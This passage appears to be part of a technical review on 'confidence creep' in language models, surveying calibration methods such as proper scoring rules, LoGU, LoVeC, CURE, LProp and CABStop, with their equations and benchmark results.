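Reducing confidence creep requires matching confidence to accuracy wherever the text makes or repeats a claim. Training that only lowers a model's average confidence can leave an answer underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end. Correcting only a final confidence score doesn't change the sentences before it.

### How a scoring rule penalises an unearned rise

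Most of the training methods rely on a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model states the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If claims are right with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $c$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-y)^2] = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

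Suppose 60% of a model's claims are right. At 60% confidence, the expected penalty is 0.24. If confidence rises to 90% while accuracy stays at 60%, the penalty becomes

$$0.6 \times (0.1)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.9)^2 = 0.33.$$

If accuracy had also risen to 90%, the penalty would have fallen to 0.09, so the rule favours a rise in confidence when accuracy rises to match.

A scoring rule's effect depends on whether it scores average confidence or the confidence in each claim. If a long answer gives 30% confidence to each claim in its first half and 90% to each claim in its second, and 60% of the claims in each half are right, its mean confidence is 60%. That matches its accuracy, so a reward based on averages would not penalize it. Scoring each claim separately gives an average penalty of 0.33 in both halves, compared with 0.24 for a model that stated 60% throughout.

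### Rewarding the reader's forecast

In 2024, Band and colleagues used a proper scoring rule to score the conclusions a reader would draw from ordinary prose. They called their goal linguistic calibration. They first sampled many answers to the same request from Llama 2 7B and had a stronger model summarise them, stating its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appeared. They then trained Llama to write such summaries itself.

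The second stage used reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a passage $z$ on a topic, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question $x$. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer $y$:

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y.$$

Suppose the footbridge opened in either 1987 or 1997, and claims like "it opened in 1987" are right 60% of the time. A passage that leaves the reader 60% sure of 1987 scores −0.67 on average, and one that leaves the reader 90% sure scores −0.98.

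Both human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from the passages than from those written by models trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The benefit carried over from trivia to biographies, for which Band and colleagues checked individual claims.

This reward can penalise a firm ending that makes a reader forget an opening hedge. But it relies on a single forecast based on the whole passage, so it doesn't identify which sentence caused the problem. The biography test also pooled claims from all positions, so among claims with the same stated confidence, underconfidence in early claims could offset overconfidence in later ones.

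A sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne opens with "I believe", gives confidence levels of 75% and 50% for details of his career, and uses "certain" at the end for the claim that he had "a profound impact" on the sport. That last claim is more confident but also vaguer. Band and colleagues think that a higher share of imprecise claims explains an unexpected gain in accuracy after the first training stage.

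### LoGU: replacing doubtful claims with hedges

Marking claims individually can attach doubt to the specific ones that warrant it. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split a model's long answers into single claims and checked each against outside sources. They rewrote some of the false ones as admissions of ignorance, such as "I am not sure when she was born", then reassembled the answers and trained the model on them.

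The first stage alone could teach a model to hedge at random. The second stage therefore used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Answers that hedged false claims ranked highest, followed by the original answers, then answers that hedged true claims.

The table shows Mistral-7B's average number of claims per answer before and after both stages. A hedge counts as justified if it is about a specific fact that the model gets wrong when asked directly.

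| Questions | Right claims | Wrong claims | Hedged claims after training | Justified hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 80.7% |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 54.6% |
| WildHallucinations | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 61.8% |

Mistral's accuracy on unhedged biographical claims rose from 38.8% to 65.4%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 51.9% to 71.4%. But Mistral's biographies lost about 21 wrong claims and gained only six hedges, so the model removed most of the errors by omitting claims rather than hedging them. On LongFact, it dropped 6.6 correct claims along with 2.5 wrong ones, and nearly half its hedges were vague or unnecessary.

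A hedge that gives no answer, such as "I am not sure when the bridge opened," helps limit confidence creep because it contains no date that later sentences could repeat as fact. But it doesn't tell the reader that 1987 is the most likely year. Band and colleagues argue that a plausible answer with a probability is more useful than an abstention.

Yang and colleagues also asked people to rate the answers. They rated a version trained with a target of 20% hedged claims the most helpful, and found answers less helpful and less fluent with a 60% target. Hedging also made people trust correct statements less in the earlier experiment on human–AI collaboration.

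### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

LoGU either hedges a claim or leaves it unhedged, with no degrees in between. LoVeC (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. If the footbridge answer ended with "the bridge dates from 1987 (6)", someone who copied only that sentence would still see that the model was unsure of the date.

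The central term in the reward averages a log score over the $n$ sentences, where $f_i$ is how factual a checker finds sentence $i$ and $c_i$ is the model's confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

This version of LoVeC uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Another version uses DPO on pairs of answers with the same sentences but different confidence scores.

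To compare the methods, the researchers had each method score the same fixed answers sentence by sentence. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Each cell shows a version of expected calibration error (ECE) for graded correctness, then the rank correlation between confidence and factuality. LUQ, the main baseline, samples other answers to the same prompt and measures how much they agree with each sentence.

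| Method | WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060, 0.09 | 0.241, 0.01 | 0.237, 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.215, 0.57 | 0.295, 0.64 | 0.232, 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on correct scores | 0.152, 0.51 | 0.258, 0.56 | 0.259, 0.53 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.025, 0.57 | 0.042, 0.65 | 0.062, 0.63 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.050, 0.60 | 0.073, 0.66 | 0.017, 0.63 |

On WildHallucinations, the untrained model's average confidence was about right, with an ECE of only 0.060, but its scores hardly distinguished true sentences from false ones. LoVeC improved both the calibration and the ability to tell true sentences from false ones. Almost all of its advantage over LUQ is in the level of confidence, because the two methods rank sentences about equally well. LoVeC was also 20 times faster than LUQ because it needs no extra samples.

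When the model wrote and scored its own text in one pass, calibration was somewhat less consistent, and the GRPO version's ECE on biographies was 0.111. All these figures combine sentences from the whole answer, so they can't show whether the last scores are as reliable as the first.

A model that sees its earlier scores could also anchor on them. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier scores have no effect, but in their appendix, hiding those scores from the GRPO version lowered its rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.43 and raised its ECE from 0.025 to 0.044. They take this as evidence that seeing earlier scores helps, but the model was trained with those scores visible, so the unfamiliar format could also explain the result. The test also doesn't rule out that the scores drift upward together.

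### CURE: training confidence separately from accuracy

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, extend the approach to individual claims with a method called CURE. The model reasons, lists its claims with a confidence for each, and then writes an answer from the claims whose confidence is above a chosen threshold.

Liu and Wang found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together led the model to give every claim high confidence, although joint rewards had worked for the small search agents described earlier. CURE therefore trains confidence first, using pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences. It then trains accuracy with a reward that leaves the confidence figures alone. In that last stage, a correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so a claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p - 0.6$ on average. Including a claim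 therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be correct.

On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the confidence attached to claims became less reliable, with ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC falling from 0.691 to 0.676. On FactBench, a set of more varied requests, both measures improved, with ECE falling from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUROC rising from 0.541 to 0.667.

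Liu and Wang print the confidence beside each claim in the final answer, which should keep the model from dropping its doubts when it turns its list into prose. The training scores only the list and the reasoning behind it.

### Scoring every step of an agent run

In an agent run, a step can be sensible even though the run is heading for failure. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October, therefore scores confidence at every step against the eventual outcome. With each action, the agent states the probability that the whole run will succeed. If that confidence is $c_t$ and the outcome is $Y$, the calibration reward for the step is

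$$1-(c_t-Y)^2.$$

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, with six attempts at each task. One control received a reward only for writing its confidence in the right format. The calibration rewards came with an extra term to stop confidence from collapsing to 0 or 100%. A "spread" term rewards values near 50%, and a "dispersion" term rewards values far from the task's average. The AUROC in the table covers the first three steps, and the ECE and Brier scores cover all steps.

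| Agent | Runs that succeed | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.250 | 0.689 |
| Format reward only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.253 | 0.708 |
| Brier reward with spread | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.761 |
| Brier reward with dispersion | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.790 |

Hathidara acknowledges that much of the large fall in ECE comes from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 ≈ 0.054, about as good as the third agent in the table.

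The spread term also builds in some overconfidence. With the weights Hathidara used, an agent with a chance $p$ of success earns the most by reporting

$$c = \frac{p+0.2}{1.4},$$

which is 18% when the true chance is 5.7%. This probably explains why the agent trained with the spread term had twice the ECE of the one trained with dispersion.

The AUROC figures are better evidence that the agents learned something about individual runs, since an agent that always reported the same confidence would score 0.5. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49.3% to between 56% and 66%, depending on which of four versions of the reward was used.

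The improvement came from recognising hard tasks. On ALFWorld, training did not measurably improve the agent's ability to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In a second environment, TextWorld, training improved this ability early in runs, raising AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three, but there was no gain over whole runs. So even rewarding every step mostly corrected the overall level of confidence and the ranking of tasks, and did little to correct confidence in attempts that went wrong halfway through.

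Hathidara also trained the agent on recorded runs, and its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. In two of them, a predictor that used only the step number and output length did better than the trained agent.

### LProp: passing the alternatives to the next step

A confidence score passed to the next step does not include the other possible answers. The footbridge agent could write "1987, 70%" in its notes and still lose the possibility of 1997. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) passes on the competing answers, each with a weight and a compressed record of the model's internal activations.

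When new evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the weights. In its simplest form, the update is

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i\,e^{\rho_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the old weight of answer $i$ and $\rho_i$ is the network's adjustment. Suppose the footbridge agent hands over weights of 0.7 for 1987 and 0.3 for 1997, and a later step fails to find the bridge in the 1991 photographs. An ideal network would set $\rho$ to $\log 0.2$ for 1987, because the search had a 20% chance of failing if that date was right, and to 0 for 1997. That brings the weight of 1987 down to the 32% in the earlier example, and the agent switches to 1997. An agent whose notes said only "opened 1987" would have had no second candidate to switch to.

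To test the method, the researchers gave private evidence to one model and passed its result to a second model, which received only that result and new, public evidence. They compared LProp with four earlier methods. SAUP and TRACER combine the uncertainty of separate steps into one risk score, UProp samples alternative decisions, and AUQ keeps the agent's written statements of confidence and explanations in memory and prompts it to reflect. The table shows the AUROC of LProp and of the best earlier method in each setting.

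| Questions | Qwen3-8B: best baseline, LProp | Mistral-7B: best baseline, LProp |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.58, 0.77 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.60, 0.69 | 0.53, 0.62 |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.45, 0.72 |
| HotpotQA (open-ended) | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.85 |

LProp's answers also scored 0.3 to 12 F1 points above the best baseline in all eight settings. On average it used 61.2% fewer tokens than AUQ and 71.1% fewer than UProp. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, LProp corrected more inherited errors than passing on only probabilities or a 128-token written summary, so the internal record seems to contain useful information that the other two leave out.

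LProp comes closest to correcting confidence at each handoff, because it can carry a doubt forward and let later evidence strengthen or weaken it. AUROC measures only ranking, though, so it would be the same if every confidence were 20 points too high. LProp also needs access to a model's internal activations and has to be fitted to each model. Shi and colleagues tested it in short, controlled exchanges. An agent using it would still have to put the final weights into words in its report.

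### CABStop: an untested stopping rule

The remaining remedies leave the model's weights alone. Instructions to preserve qualifiers reduce overstatement without eliminating it, and steering each word with a stronger model reduced later false claims at the cost of running that model too. Hiremath and Hiremath propose a simpler intervention called CABStop, which halts a reasoning trace when the model's confidence exceeds an estimate of its accuracy by more than a set margin:

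$$\hat{p}_t - \hat{\alpha}_t > \delta.$$

The suggested margin $\delta$ is 10 points. The accuracy estimate $\hat{\alpha}_t$ could be the share of five continuations of the reasoning so far that agree with the model's answer. If the model is 90% confident that the answer is 1987 and three of the five continuations agree, the accuracy estimate is 60%. The 30-point difference exceeds the margin, so the reasoning stops.

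CABStop then returns the answer with its 90% confidence unchanged, so it can prevent a further rise but doesn't correct the one that triggered it. Returning the 60% estimate instead would be an improvement.

Hiremath and Hiremath point out that the rule also fails if the continuations all make the same error. If all five wrongly answer 1987, the estimated accuracy is 100% and the reasoning continues. Such agreement is likely after an early mistake, because all five continuations start from the text that contains it.

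The argument that the rule is optimal also fails. It assumes that accuracy stays level and confidence never falls, so the difference between them can only grow. Under that assumption, a rule with a 5-point margin would stop sooner and with a smaller error than one with a 10-point margin.

Stopping can also do harm when more reasoning would reduce overconfidence. Llama-3.1-8B's overconfidence gap started far above 10 points, and heavy reasoning halved it. With an accurate estimate and a 10-point margin, CABStop would usually have halted the model at the first check and prevented that improvement. Hiremath and Hiremath have not tested the rule, and they say it needs validation before deployment.

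### Starting again in a fresh context

If a model's own text inflates its confidence, asking the question again without that text should help. Earlier results support this. Gemma's excess confidence disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues hid its first answer, and GPT-4 identified most of its own false justifications as false in a new session.

LUQ applies the idea to each sentence of a long answer. Averaging its scores with LoVeC's raised the rank correlation by about 5 points, so fresh samples evidently add information that a model's running scores lack. But sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes in every sample. If the model never learned the date, looking it up will help more than asking again, just as search helped more than longer reasoning.

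LoGU's experiments suggest that a second pass over the same draft is a weak way to reduce unwarranted confidence. In one baseline, the model wrote an answer and then revised its uncertain facts into hedges.

| Method, biographies | Mistral-7B: accuracy, wrong claims | Llama-3-8B: accuracy, wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 38.8%, 27.9 | 51.9%, 20.4 |
| Revision of its own draft | 38.3%, 27.2 | 51.8%, 18.8 |
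| Request to hedge from the start | 43.6%, 22.3 | 53.8%, 14.9 |

Revision hardly changed the result, and a simple request to hedge while writing worked better. The models may have been less likely to lower their confidence in a claim when the context showed that they had made it, as Gemma was. But the prompts also differed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Checking the ending against the opening hedge

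A more targeted proposal is to have a separate model compare an answer's last claims with its first ones. The checker would:

1. list the claims that the opening hedges;
2. find each later sentence that repeats one of them or depends on it;
3. look for a source or a calculation in between that would justify firmer wording;
4. restore the hedge if there is none.

In the footbridge answer, the checker would have to notice that the conclusion about the safety code depends on the hedged date. The corrected ending might read, "If the bridge dates from 1987, it predates the 1990 safety code."

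Researchers have tested some parts of such a check. The judge in *From 'May' to 'Is'* could detect changes in certainty between two versions of a sentence, and Kaliutau's checklist made judges much less likely to approve a strengthened claim. The checklist also led one judge to reject harmless changes, so a checker might restore hedges that had been dropped for good reason. A checker that couldn't open sources could also mistake an invented one, such as the CV gpt-oss-20b claimed to partly remember, for grounds for confidence.

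This check would correct the wording where creep matters most, but only for claims the model hedged to begin with, so it would miss a false claim stated flatly from the start. Restoring "may" also wouldn't lower the probability the model assigns to its answer, which could still affect what it writes or does next. Combining the check with a fresh estimate of each claim's probability would show whether the opening hedge was the right strength.

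### What OpenAI's specification asks for

Developers also set targets for how their models should express doubt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends the models in its products to behave. The first version, from 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star" towards which OpenAI is still adjusting its systems, so its rules are aims and do not guarantee how a model behaves.

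A short instruction such as "Express uncertainty" would not make clear how to judge the footbridge answer, which does express uncertainty in its first sentence. A test for confidence creep would have to check whether the answer still expresses doubt about 1987 wherever it relies on that date.
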